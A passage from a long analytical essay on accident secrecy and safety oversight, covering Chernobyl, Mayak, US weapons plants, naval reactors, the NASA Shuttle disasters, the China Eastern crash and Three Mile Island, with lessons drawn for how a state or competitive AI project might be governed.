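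| They ran all eight main pumps | No rule forbade this, but some pumps exceeded their flow limit |
| They disabled an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown would probably not have saved the reactor |
| They left too few rods in the core | They did break this rule, and it mattered more than INSAG had understood |

INSAG still judged the operators' critical actions to be very poor, above all their decision to change the test plan on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. But it now gave much more weight to the design, and called it "reprehensible" that people had known of the rod flaw for so long without removing it. Dyatlov (1995), who had gone to prison for his part in the accident, disputed the revised account too in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*.

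The Soviet specialists had left the rod flaw out of their presentation in Vienna. A later internal report by the Kurchatov Institute added a statement missing from the official version, that design deficiencies in the reactor and its rods had emerged during the operators' violations. Some Western analysts found it hard to reproduce the published power surge from the steam effect alone, so they looked for another cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987. Foreign scientists with no access to the plant had therefore helped to expose a flaw that its designers had kept from them, but only after the explosion had given them a reason to look and some data to work with.

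However, Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that Western nuclear spokesmen also repeated the Soviet emphasis on human error, because they wanted to reassure the public that nothing similar could happen at home. Blaming a few operators suited both the Soviet authorities and the Western nuclear industry.

### The waste tank at Mayak

Soviet officials hid earlier disasters more completely, but it is less clear that these accidents were repeated. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak, the plutonium plant in the Urals. Its cooling system had failed, and the waste had dried into explosive salts. The blast sent about a tenth of the tank's radioactivity downwind. A regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights. The authorities moved about 1,100 people out of the nearest villages within ten days, but most of the roughly 10,000 who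 eventually had to leave waited at least eight months. Officials did not tell them why they were moving.

In 1976 the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist*, assuming that Western specialists already knew about it. The chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then pieced together evidence from Soviet papers that described plants, fish and animals in contaminated areas without giving the source of the contamination. American scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did a similar analysis and also concluded that a major accident had happened. The Soviet government admitted it in 1989.

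The CIA had received reports of an accident in the Urals around the end of the 1950s, according to documents it released in 1977 after a freedom of information request. Critics suspected that it had kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. It may instead have been protecting its sources, and the documents do not settle the question. American plants were also storing hot waste in tanks, so an explanation of the Mayak explosion would have been useful to their operators.

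Mayak does not fit the pattern of Leningrad and Chernobyl, because no second waste tank exploded on that scale in the Soviet Union. The accident happened inside one ministry, whose engineers could see the crater and learn from it without a public report. The concealment harmed people outside the ministry, leaving villagers unable to protect themselves and other countries unaware that they should check their own tanks.

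### A rocket, an oxygen chamber and Apollo 1

The worst launch-pad accident in history followed a similar course. In October 1960, engineers at the Baikonur launch site were preparing the first flight of the R-16, an intercontinental missile, under pressure to launch it before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. They found electrical faults after fuelling the rocket. Draining it would have meant a long delay, so Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, let repairs go ahead on the pad with many people still around it. On 24 October a control device fired the second-stage engine, which ignited the fuel below. Nedelin was among the dead, and estimates of the total run from fewer than 80 to more than 120.

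The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and a Soviet magazine told the true story only in 1989. But survivors within the programme knew exactly what had gone wrong. The military tightened its launch rules, and the R-16 flew the February after the explosion. The main cause of the disaster was haste in an arms race rather than a lack of warning from earlier accidents, so openness would have helped only if fear of public criticism had made Nedelin more patient.

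Writers who claim that Soviet secrecy killed foreigners most often cite the death of Valentin Bondarenko. In March 1961 the 24-year-old trainee cosmonaut was spending days alone in an oxygen-rich, low-pressure chamber in Moscow. He cleaned his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and threw it away, and it landed on a hot plate. Fire spread through the chamber, staff needed minutes to equalise the pressure and open the door, and he died of his burns within a day. *Izvestia* published an account in 1986. Some writers on space history, notably the American James Oberg, have suggested that earlier publication might have saved the crew of Apollo 1, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, who died on 27 January 1967 when fire broke out in a cabin full of pure oxygen during a ground test.

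The claim is weak, because NASA already had plenty of evidence about such fires. In 1962, oxygen-rich test chambers caught fire at an American air force base in Texas and at a navy laboratory in Philadelphia. In 1965, two navy divers died in a chamber fire in Washington. In April 1966, Apollo life-support equipment caught fire during a test in oxygen. That autumn, a senior executive at General Electric, a NASA contractor, wrote to warn the Apollo programme's manager about the danger. But the Mercury and Gemini capsules had used pure oxygen without a fire, and NASA did not classify the 1967 test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel.

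The death of a trainee cosmonaut might have got more attention than these accidents did, and might have prompted someone to ask why the Apollo hatch took more than a minute to open. That is a reason to publish such deaths, but it is weak support for the claim that publication would have prevented the Apollo 1 fire. If anything, Apollo 1 shows that an organisation can ignore warnings it is free to read.

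### Secrecy and the other explanations

*Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster* (2026), published by the American libertarian magazine Reason for the accident's fortieth anniversary, blames central planning and totalitarian secrecy. According to the article, Soviet planners rushed into nuclear power in the late 1960s after deciding they had misjudged the country's energy needs. They left out Western-style containment buildings, which would have added 25% to 30% to the cost of a plant. In 1985 the power minister ruled that information about the energy industry's harm to workers, the public or the environment was unfit for publication.

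Reason cites KGB files in which informers at Chernobyl reported poor concrete in 1973, gross breaches of construction standards in 1978 and dangerous technical flaws in the plant's reactors in 1984. In 1983 a lieutenant colonel described Chernobyl's reactors as the most dangerous from the standpoint of future use. The Soviet state therefore had something like an inspection service, parts of which were perceptive. But its reports went secretly to officials who could ignore them, and no plant manager faced a court, a newspaper or a regulator because of them.

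Reason's argument also has weaknesses. Reason repeats the claim that the Mayak explosion exposed 270,000 people to high levels of radiation, but that is roughly the population of the whole contaminated area, and most of them received small doses. Central planning alone also cannot explain the accidents. Leningrad's operators restarted a malfunctioning reactor to meet a quota, but a private operator losing revenue by the hour could feel the same pressure to restart.

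Poverty contributed to the Chernobyl accident. Soviet computers and codes were so backward that three-dimensional models of the reactor became available only shortly before the accident. Planners considered three designs for the plant and chose the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get, although it came out worst on engineering and economic grounds. Bad design was clearly a necessary cause too. But the designers had identified the main defects by 1984, and less than a month and a half after the explosion they announced fixes such as extra absorbers and a higher minimum number of rods. Before the accident, then, they apparently lacked a reason to act more than they lacked the means.

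An independent regulator might have provided a check, but the Soviet nuclear safety committee was part of the weapons ministry until 1984. It approved a reactor design that broke the country's own safety rules, although the designers had neither listed nor justified the violations. Even after 1984, INSAG found, the committee could not resist pressure for production. One Kurchatov specialist admitted after the Chernobyl accident that years of running military reactors without accidents had persuaded the industry that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, blames the flawed design, poorly trained staff and the Soviet Union's Cold War isolation. That isolation was partly a matter of secrecy.

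The evidence fits a combination of secrecy and weak regulation better than either alone. Secrecy kept the operators ignorant, and the lack of a strong regulator left the designers free to do nothing. Much of the secrecy was between two ministries of the same government, so moving AI companies into a single project would not guarantee that its divisions told each other about accidents.

The natural reply to Reason is that state secrecy about weapons programmes led to concealment in Western democracies too. Eleven days after the Mayak explosion, a fire broke out at Windscale in a British reactor that made plutonium for bombs. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full inquiry report, partly because he feared it would discourage the Americans from sharing nuclear secrets. The public could not read it until 1988.

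The two governments differed in how much they could hide. Britain announced the Windscale fire and within days banned the sale of milk from nearby farms. After Chernobyl, according to Reason, officials in Belarus stopped private appeals to keep children off fresh milk, saying the appeals might cause panic. Reason cites an estimate that the reactor's radioactive iodine caused about a quarter of the 19,000 thyroid cancers later found in people who were under 18 at the time.

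In March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union ended, a fuel channel ruptured in the Leningrad plant's third reactor. The plant, the reactor type and the kind of failure were much the same as in 1975, but this time other operators could hear about it at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Radioactivity Leaked by Russian Nuclear Plant* (1992) gave officials' account of the leak the next day. *Leningrad Operating History*, from the American national laboratory PNNL, reports that the ministry blamed a faulty valve. The reactor was back at full power in June.

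### Accidents chosen because they happened

These cases are all famous because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often secrecy leads to a repeated accident. Measuring that would require lists of faults in both secret and open programmes, and a count of how many recurred in each. Records of many hidden faults that never caused a disaster are probably still in closed archives.

About 15 RBMK reactors had run for a total of some 80 reactor-years by April 1986, when one of them exploded. Most of their crews were as badly informed as Chernobyl's, and psychologists who compared Chernobyl's staff with those at other Soviet plants found them no better and no worse. The crews' ignorance made a disaster much more likely than it should have been, though a historian who looked only at the reactor that exploded might conclude that it made one almost inevitable.

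Open information did not always help either. American investigators published lessons from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, including the need for better operator training and systematic study of past faults. The IAEA's director general wrote in 1992 that the Soviet Union had not acted on those lessons before Chernobyl.

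## State programmes outside the Soviet Union: weapons plants, naval reactors, NASA and Chinese airlines

The Soviet programmes combined state control, secrecy and weak inspection, so it is hard to tell how much harm each of the three did. Other governments have run dangerous technologies with different combinations of these features. The American nuclear weapons plants were secret and inspected themselves. The US Navy's reactor programme was also secret, but it checked its own work far more strictly. NASA had weak internal checks but worked largely in public. China's airlines belong to the state, but they compete with one another and fly under international rules.

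### Weapons plants that inspected themselves

During the Second World War the US Army hired private companies to build and run the Manhattan Project's plants, and nobody outside the project oversaw their safety. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over in January 1947 with a legal duty both to produce nuclear weapons and to produce them safely.

Seven years later Congress allowed private companies to own reactors if they got a licence from the commission, but the commission's own plants needed none. Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history prepared for that board, describes how safety oversight of the two groups then diverged. At first the commission's safety reviews were equally loose for both. But licensing made it write standards that it could defend in public, hire more inspectors and hold hearings, and opponents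 could challenge its decisions in court.

The weapons plants faced none of this. The commission's staff wrote safety orders into the contracts of the companies that ran the plants, but the companies tended to treat the orders as "'goals' to be met over time". The commission could in theory cancel a contract, but it had few qualified inspectors and needed the contractors to keep making bombs.

This comparison is closer than most because one agency ran both systems in the same years with much the same knowledge. But the weapons plants had less outside scrutiny and were more exposed to the arms race, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

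The Department of Energy took over the weapons plants in 1977 and continued to regulate them itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the civilian regulator made reactor owners improve their training and record-keeping. A panel that reviewed the department's own reactors in 1981 found only isolated corrections, and judged that the department lagged behind private industry in its rules for selecting and training operators. The plants were also putting off maintenance to meet rising demand for warheads. In 1987 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, still described "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors".

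### Rocky Flats and Hanford

From 1952 to 1989 the Rocky Flats plant, outside Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb parts. Plutonium metal can catch fire by itself in air, and the smoke can carry particles that are dangerous to inhale. A serious fire in September 1957 released plutonium outside the plant. According to Albright and O'Neill's *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats*, neither the public nor Colorado's state government learned of the release. At the time, the federal government would not even confirm that the plant handled plutonium.

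In May 1969 a worse fire started in oily rags flecked with plutonium and spread through a production building. The building held 7,641 pounds of plutonium, according to the encyclopedia article *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*. Firefighters kept most of the contamination inside. General Edward Giller, who directed the commission's military work, told Congress the following year that they might have failed to contain a slightly larger fire, and that hundreds of square miles might then have needed cleaning up. Yet the official responsible for the plant's nuclear emergency planning told the commission's investigators that the plant needed no plans for off-site damage, because serious off-site contamination was impossible.

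Albright and O'Neill believe that secrecy and an obsession with production led the plant to ignore the lessons of the 1957 fire. The plant certainly ignored many of the commission's fire standards for much of its history. But its managers knew about that fire. Secrecy kept the facts from people who might have forced them to act, such as state officials and the residents of Denver, whereas at Chernobyl it left the operators themselves ignorant.

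After the second fire, independent scientists forced the plant to admit that plutonium had escaped, and the commission eventually improved fire protection across the weapons complex. The cost of the damage may have mattered as much as the publicity, since Offenhauer ranks the fire as the second most expensive industrial fire in American history.

The public was lucky at Rocky Flats. A state health study of about ten years found that the plant's releases had caused few health risks to people living nearby. Ordinary accident statistics would therefore show little about the plant, even though it came close to contaminating a large city twice in 12 years.

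Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for nuclear bombs and released large amounts of radioactivity. Its first processing plants had no effective filters for radioactive iodine, which settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland. Later reconstructions put the total iodine release at roughly 700,000 curies, most of it by the end of 1947. In December 1949, Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies without warning its neighbours, in an experiment known as the Green Run, to test methods of detecting Soviet plutonium plants.

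They learned about these releases in 1986, when the Department of Energy opened some 19,000 pages of records. A large study later found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, though it could not rule out a small effect. Even so, because the releases were kept secret, families had gone without the kind of protection that the British milk ban gave people near Windscale.

The Atomic Energy Commission published accounts of its criticality accidents, which mostly injured its own workers and revealed little about production. Disclosing Hanford's iodine releases might have helped a foreign scientist estimate how much plutonium the plant was making, and would have alarmed voters. A secret programme may therefore be open about the accidents that are easiest to discuss.

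### A board that could only advise

Courts were the first outsiders to limit the Department of Energy's control over its plants. In 1983 the public learned that the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Environmental groups sued, and the department claimed that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from the federal law on hazardous waste. A judge rejected the claim in 1984, but his ruling did not cover nuclear safety.

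Chernobyl persuaded many members of Congress that nuclear safety needed an outside check too. Senator John Glenn proposed a board to oversee the plants, but other policymakers feared that a powerful regulator would cause delays amounting to "unilateral disarmament". The compromise, which became law in September 1988, created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its five members must be experts in nuclear safety, and at first it could hire up to 100 staff. The Board can inspect plants, summon witnesses and publish recommendations. The energy secretary must answer each recommendation but may reject it, and the Board cannot fine anyone or order a plant to close.

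The day after the law passed, the public first learned details of 30 serious accidents at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, from a 1985 memo released at a congressional hearing. Du Pont, the company that ran the reactors, had written the memo.

All the main production plants had shut down for safety reasons by the time the Board began work in October 1989, and the department was preparing to restart them. At Savannah River, the Board asked for better training of reactor operators, and its members, staff and consultants spent more than 300 hours watching the crews. It accepted a restart at 30% of full power because the evidence did not show that the emergency cooling would be adequate at much higher power. Herbert Kouts, a Board member, recalled that the plant staff had at first asked why anyone was bothering them when they had run a safe plant for years.

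At Rocky Flats, about 62 pounds of plutonium had collected in the ventilation ducts. An official there said that less than 400 grams could not start a chain reaction, even on the most cautious assumptions. The ducts held about 70 times that amount, spread over several buildings. The Board told the department to remove enough plutonium before restarting the plant to prevent an accident. Congress also gave the Board a power at Rocky Flats that it lacked elsewhere, to keep each plutonium building closed until it found that the public was adequately protected.

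At Hanford, 177 tanks held more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste, and senators worried that some of the older ones might explode. The contractor thought this unlikely, and the Board's experts found no immediate danger in those tanks. But their questions revealed that some of the newer tanks were generating hydrogen, a potentially more serious problem. This is the clearest example of outside inspectors uncovering a hazard that the people in charge had paid too little attention to.

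Nobody can measure how much safer the Board made the plants. Weapons production ended in 1992 and the Savannah River reactor ran only briefly, so there are no later years of similar work to compare with the old accident rate. Energy Secretary James Watkins was also reorganising the department in 1989 and sending his own inspection teams to the plants, which makes the Board's effect hard to separate from his. Offenhauer, whose history was written for the Board, reports that energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the Board's first two decades, but this does not show that the recommendations were carried out well.

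The DNFSB has argued that Congress was right to make it an adviser, because full regulation might cause delays that harmed national security. But an advisory board depends heavily on the goodwill of the Department of Energy. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the Board's access to information and staff, and Congress had to strengthen its legal right of access the following year.

### American and Soviet naval reactors

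The Navy's reactor programme is the best evidence that a secret state monopoly can be safe. The Navy shared responsibility for it with the Atomic Energy Commission, which also oversaw Rocky Flats. The two were so similar in ownership, scrutiny and foreign rivalry that any large difference in safety must come mainly from the technology or from how each worked internally.

The Navy says its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. If accidents happened once every 2,300 reactor-years on average, there would be about a one in 20 chance of a record this clean, so the true rate is probably lower. Outsiders can't check all of the Navy's files, but a serious accident would be hard to hide because its ships visit foreign ports that monitor the water.

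The Soviet record emerged mostly after 1990, through Russian officials, former crew members and researchers. The table lists six of the best-documented reactor accidents in the Soviet submarine fleet. It includes only deaths that occurred fairly soon after each accident, because sources disagree about later deaths from radiation.

| Year | Submarine | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | K-19 | A cooling pipe failed at sea, and the reactor had no backup cooling | 8 |
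| 1965 | K-11 | A chain reaction started during refuelling | None reported |
| 1968 | K-27 | Fuel overheated in a reactor cooled by liquid metal | 9 |
| 1968 | K-140 | A reactor started by itself in a shipyard | None reported |
| 1970 | K-320 | A reactor started during construction | 3 |
| 1985 | K-431 | A chain reaction and explosion during refuelling at Chazhma Bay | 10 |

This difference very likely reflects a real difference in safety rather than luck. If the two fleets had been equally safe and had run their reactors for the same total time, the chance of all six accidents being Soviet would have been about one in 64. Most Soviet nuclear submarines had two reactors, however, while nearly all American ones had one. If the Soviet fleet had accumulated twice as many reactor-years, the chance would have been about one in 11. The Soviet Navy also had reactor accidents beyond these six, while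 the American navy had none, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, ran the American naval reactor programme from its beginnings in the late 1940s until 1982. He held positions in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so the admirals who wanted submarines at sea did not have the final say on reactor safety. Congress protected him when the Navy tried to retire him in the early 1950s. The admirals commanded the ships, but Rickover's office decided how the reactors should be designed, run and repaired throughout each ship's life.

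Long tenure meant that people lived with the consequences of their decisions. When Rickover left, President Reagan signed an order giving Rickover's successors eight-year terms, far longer than most military postings, and Congress later wrote this into law. Only seven people led the programme between 1949 and 2023. Its good record has continued for more than 40 years since Rickover left, which suggests that it depended on more than his personality.

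Rickover interviewed the officers who applied to the programme and rejected many. Those he accepted spent about six months in a classroom and another six running a reactor on land before they went to sea. Examiners from outside the ship still test each crew regularly, and a crew that fails may have to stop operating its reactor until it has retrained. Rickover also placed representatives in shipyards and laboratories who reported directly to him and could stop work, even when a ship was late.

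Rickover was cautious about design as well. The submarine Seawolf first sailed with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but its steam system leaked, and he had the reactor replaced with a water-cooled one. Soviet designers pursued liquid-metal cooling for longer because it promised small, powerful reactors, and they used it in submarines including K-27. Soviet shipyards were also hurrying to catch up, and K-19 went to sea without a backup cooling system. The men who died on K-19 had gone into the reactor compartment to weld an improvised one.

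The Navy used all these features together, so its record cannot show which mattered most. The Army provides a partial comparison, because it ran small reactors under the same commission without Rickover's system. In January 1961, three men were servicing one of these reactors, SL-1 in Idaho, when one of them pulled the central control rod too far out by hand. The reactor exploded and killed all three. Investigators found that the reactor had stayed in use even though its control rods had been sticking and material inside its core had been deteriorating. One accident at an experimental reactor is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the Navy's good record came from Rickover's methods rather than from American engineering in general.

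Reactor safety did not guarantee submarine safety. The Navy lost the nuclear submarine Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with 228 men aboard in total. It blames neither loss on a reactor accident, but Thresher probably sank after seawater leaked into the engine room and the reactor shut down, and the procedure for restarting it was slow. Rickover's office later introduced a faster one. The Navy also created the SUBSAFE programme to certify every part of a submarine that keeps water out, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. The Navy kept most of the Thresher inquiry secret until a retired submariner sued for the records and a judge ordered their release in 2020.

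Sailors have been dishonest even in this system. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped checks on the reactor's water and forged the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating in exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina, where the cheating had gone on for about seven years. The Navy found out because a sailor who was offered the answers reported it. Strict internal checks had missed the cheating until then, though they also gave the sailor somewhere to report it.

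The Navy's methods were hard to copy. Offenhauer describes how the civilian nuclear regulator modelled itself on the Navy after Three Mile Island, and how Watkins, a former nuclear submariner, tried to bring the Navy's discipline to the weapons plants. He found a department that trusted contractors to supervise themselves. The same government produced both Rickover's programme and the weapons plants, so a state AI project would not automatically resemble Rickover's.

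### Two public inquiries at NASA

NASA was a state agency with no American rival in human spaceflight, but it launched on live television, and investigators held public hearings and published long reports after each Shuttle disaster. The hearings and reports give a much fuller account of how its managers reasoned than is available for any secret programme.

Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint, but cold made them stiff, and it was 36°F at launch. The presidential commission led by William Rogers found signs of heat damage to the rings on only four of 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, but on every launch in colder weather.

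The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then withdrew the recommendation, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' advice.

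The commission called one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist to the discussion with Thiokol. NASA had cut its safety staff since the Moon landings, and at the Alabama centre that managed the boosters, the safety office reported to the people whose work it was meant to check.

The schedule also put pressure on managers. NASA flew nine Shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990, although it was short of spare parts and training time. The government had decided to launch nearly all its satellites on the Shuttle, and the commission concluded that relying on one vehicle had created "relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". The pressure did not come from a rival shuttle builder. The commission recommended that the country avoid depending on a single launch system again.

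That finding is a problem for the racing argument, because here a monopoly caused the haste. The US government had no other way to reach orbit, so every Shuttle delay held up military and scientific missions as well as NASA's own. A single national AI project could face similar pressure if the armed forces and other agencies were all waiting for its next system. The Shuttle had some competition for commercial customers from Europe's Ariane rocket, but the Shuttle's commitments to the US government were a large part of the problem.

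In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed NASA's rules, but that the rules had come to accept a known fault. She disputes the popular account that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. The original design did not allow hot gas to reach the seals. When a seal came back damaged in 1981, engineers studied it and decided there was enough margin to fly again. Each safe flight then made slightly worse damage look normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

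If Vaughan is right, honest people can gradually come to accept a dangerous fault over successive flights. Punishing managers might have been enough if they had broken the rules, but on her account somebody who did not take part in the earlier decisions has to ask whether the fault should be there at all. She also thinks schedule pressure had become so familiar that managers no longer noticed how it shaped their judgement.

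The same thing happened with the foam insulation on the Shuttle's fuel tank. The design requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster, and managers let flights continue while engineers investigated. On 16 January 2003 a piece weighing about 1.7 pounds hit Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the orbiter broke up.

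NASA was again working to a deadline. After large cost overruns had damaged its credibility, it had promised the White House and Congress that it would finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. It had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Safety staff still relied on the Shuttle programme for much of their funding, 17 years after the Rogers Commission had asked for an independent safety office. NASA had created one at its headquarters but had not given it direct authority over safety staff elsewhere.

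The Columbia board compared NASA with the Navy's reactor programme and SUBSAFE. It recommended an independent technical authority to decide whether departures from the design were acceptable. The authority would have its own budget and no responsibility for schedules or costs. This was close to the position Rickover had held since the 1950s.

Openness helped the investigators. In February 1986 Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer, told the Rogers Commission that his company had at first opposed the launch, which NASA's witnesses had not made clear. When Thiokol demoted him, members of Congress protested and the company gave him a senior job again. Commission member Richard Feynman, a physicist, put a piece of the rubber into iced water at a televised hearing to show that it lost its springiness. A secret inquiry could have established the same facts, but NASA could have ignored them more easily.

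Even so, the public inquiries into the Challenger and Columbia disasters, 17 years apart, found much the same faults. Between the two, the Shuttle flew 87 missions without losing a crew, which probably weakened the memory of the first. The Navy's reactor programme received far less publicity but had a stronger internal authority and a better record. The comparison is imperfect, because launching a rocket is riskier than running a reactor and happens far less often, but it suggests that public scrutiny works poorly when nobody inside the organisation has the power to act on it.

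### China's airlines and the missing crash report

China once ran its airlines much as the Soviet Union ran Aeroflot. Until the 1980s, a single agency, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), wrote the rules, owned the aircraft and flew them. The government then split the flying operations into separate airlines, and in 2002 it removed the largest ones from the agency's control, leaving the agency as their regulator. The state still owns the biggest airlines, but they compete with one another and with private carriers.

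Flying in China was dangerous in the 1990s. Three crashes in 1992 and 1994, at Nanjing, Guilin and Xi'an, killed more than 400 people. China's aviation regulator rewrote its rules to follow American ones, with help from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, and replaced Soviet aircraft with newer Western models. Airlines that wanted to join international alliances or sell seats with foreign partners also had to pass foreign safety audits. After a crash at Yichun killed 44 people in August 2010, Chinese airlines went more than 11 years without another fatal crash.

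State ownership is therefore compatible with a very good safety record, even without a free press. But over the same period China became richer, its pilots gained experience, its fleet became newer, and flying got safer almost everywhere. Separating the regulator from the airlines probably helped, but there were too few crashes to measure how much.

The streak ended on 21 March 2022, when China Eastern flight MU5735, a Boeing 737-800, dived into a hillside in southern China and killed all 132 people aboard. International guidelines ask investigators to publish a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise a statement on each anniversary. AsiaOne's *4 years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers* (2026) reported that the investigating agency gave its last update in March 2024 and missed the next two anniversaries. Its earlier statements mentioned no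 fault in the aircraft before take-off and no problem with the weather or the crew's qualifications.

A member of the public asked for the findings, and the agency refused. It said that disclosure might endanger national security and social stability, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*, citing a Hong Kong outlet.

The best evidence has come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which analysed the flight data recorder because Boeing is American. It released the data on 1 May 2026 in response to a public records request. The fuel switches for both engines had moved to "cutoff" at the same moment, while the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so an accidental knock is very unlikely. *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*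 (Regan, 2026) quotes an analyst who saw no sign that anyone had tried to restart the engines.

Jeff Guzzetti, a former American crash investigator, thought the back-and-forth movements of the control wheel looked like a struggle in the cockpit, according to WTOP's *Both engines shut off and cockpit struggle came before 2022 China plane* (2026). He called the evidence inconclusive. The recorder lost power at 26,000 feet. The NTSB has not released a transcript of the cockpit voice recording, which is for the Chinese authorities to publish. The NTSB also stressed that the finding of cause was up to China, according to AVweb's *NTSB Data Points To Fuel Cutoff In Deadly China Eastern 737 Crash*.

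If a pilot crashed the aircraft on purpose, the delay has probably not exposed other passengers to a mechanical fault. But airlines have lost a chance to learn what state of mind the pilot was in, what colleagues had noticed and whether the rest of the crew could have prevented the crash. Other airlines might have used that information, because pilots in many countries hide mental illness for fear of losing their licences. The Chinese agency presumably knows more and may have changed its rules privately, as the Soviet nuclear ministry did after the explosion at Mayak.

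By November 2026 China had still not published a final report. Many other countries also fall short. According to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), investigators publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under international rules. Governments usually blame a shortage of qualified staff, though some cases are sensitive because someone may have brought the aircraft down deliberately. Aviation has the most developed system of any industry for sharing the causes of accidents, yet a state can withhold its findings for years and no international body can force it to publish them.

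## Competitive industries: Three Mile Island, airlines, the 737 MAX and private crewed vehicles

Before 1979 the American nuclear power industry had most of the safeguards that the Soviet one lacked. Dozens of companies owned reactors, the regulator was separate from them, and opponents could go to the press or the courts. Even so, the industry repeated a mistake that some of its engineers already understood.

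### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators believed the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a gauge reading led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut the flow. About half of the core melted.

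The containment building held nearly all the radioactivity, and people nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) still called the accident the worst in the history of commercial nuclear power.

In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there cut the emergency water too. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and that someone noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. Early in 1978 an engineer at the manufacturer wrote that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel, and asked for clearer instructions for operators. His memo stalled inside the company, which sent utilities no new instructions before the accident at Three Mile Island.

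A ministry had barred outsiders from the inquiry at Leningrad, but nobody hid the Davis-Besse event, and the civilian regulator, the NRC, knew about it. The warning had no effect because no one had the job of picking out the dangerous ones from the many fault reports that plants filed and checking that every plant had acted on them.

### Inspectors from other utilities

The utilities gave that job to a body of their own, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in Atlanta in December 1979. Every American company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of Nautilus, the Navy's first nuclear submarine, so he brought some of Rickover's methods with him.

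Roughly every two years, an INPO team of about 20 people spends about two weeks at each plant. Some work for INPO, and others are engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. They watch crews in the control room and on the simulator, follow maintenance jobs, and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often go further than the law requires. The team gives its findings to the utility's chief executive, with a grade from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also studies fault reports from each plant, tells the others what to change, and checks at the next visit whether they have done it.

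Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* treats the nuclear industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' main reason for accepting it, which was that an accident at the worst-run plant in the country could turn the public against all of them. Rees interviewed well over a hundred people and describes appalling safety practices before 1979. Chief executives learned at private meetings how their plants compared with everyone else's, and some evidently found a bad grade in front of their peers harder to bear than a fine.

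Financial incentives reinforced the pressure. In 1980 the utilities set up a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover the cost of replacement power after an accident. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Each owner's contribution is now capped at more than $150 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across the industry. This reduces Shavell's problem of firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause, though the damage from a very large accident could still exceed the available funds.

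INPO cannot close a plant. It had criticised Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, for years without much effect when the NRC ordered the plant to shut in March 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was to blame, and the chairman and the president left in 1988. They left only after the regulator had stopped the plant's income.

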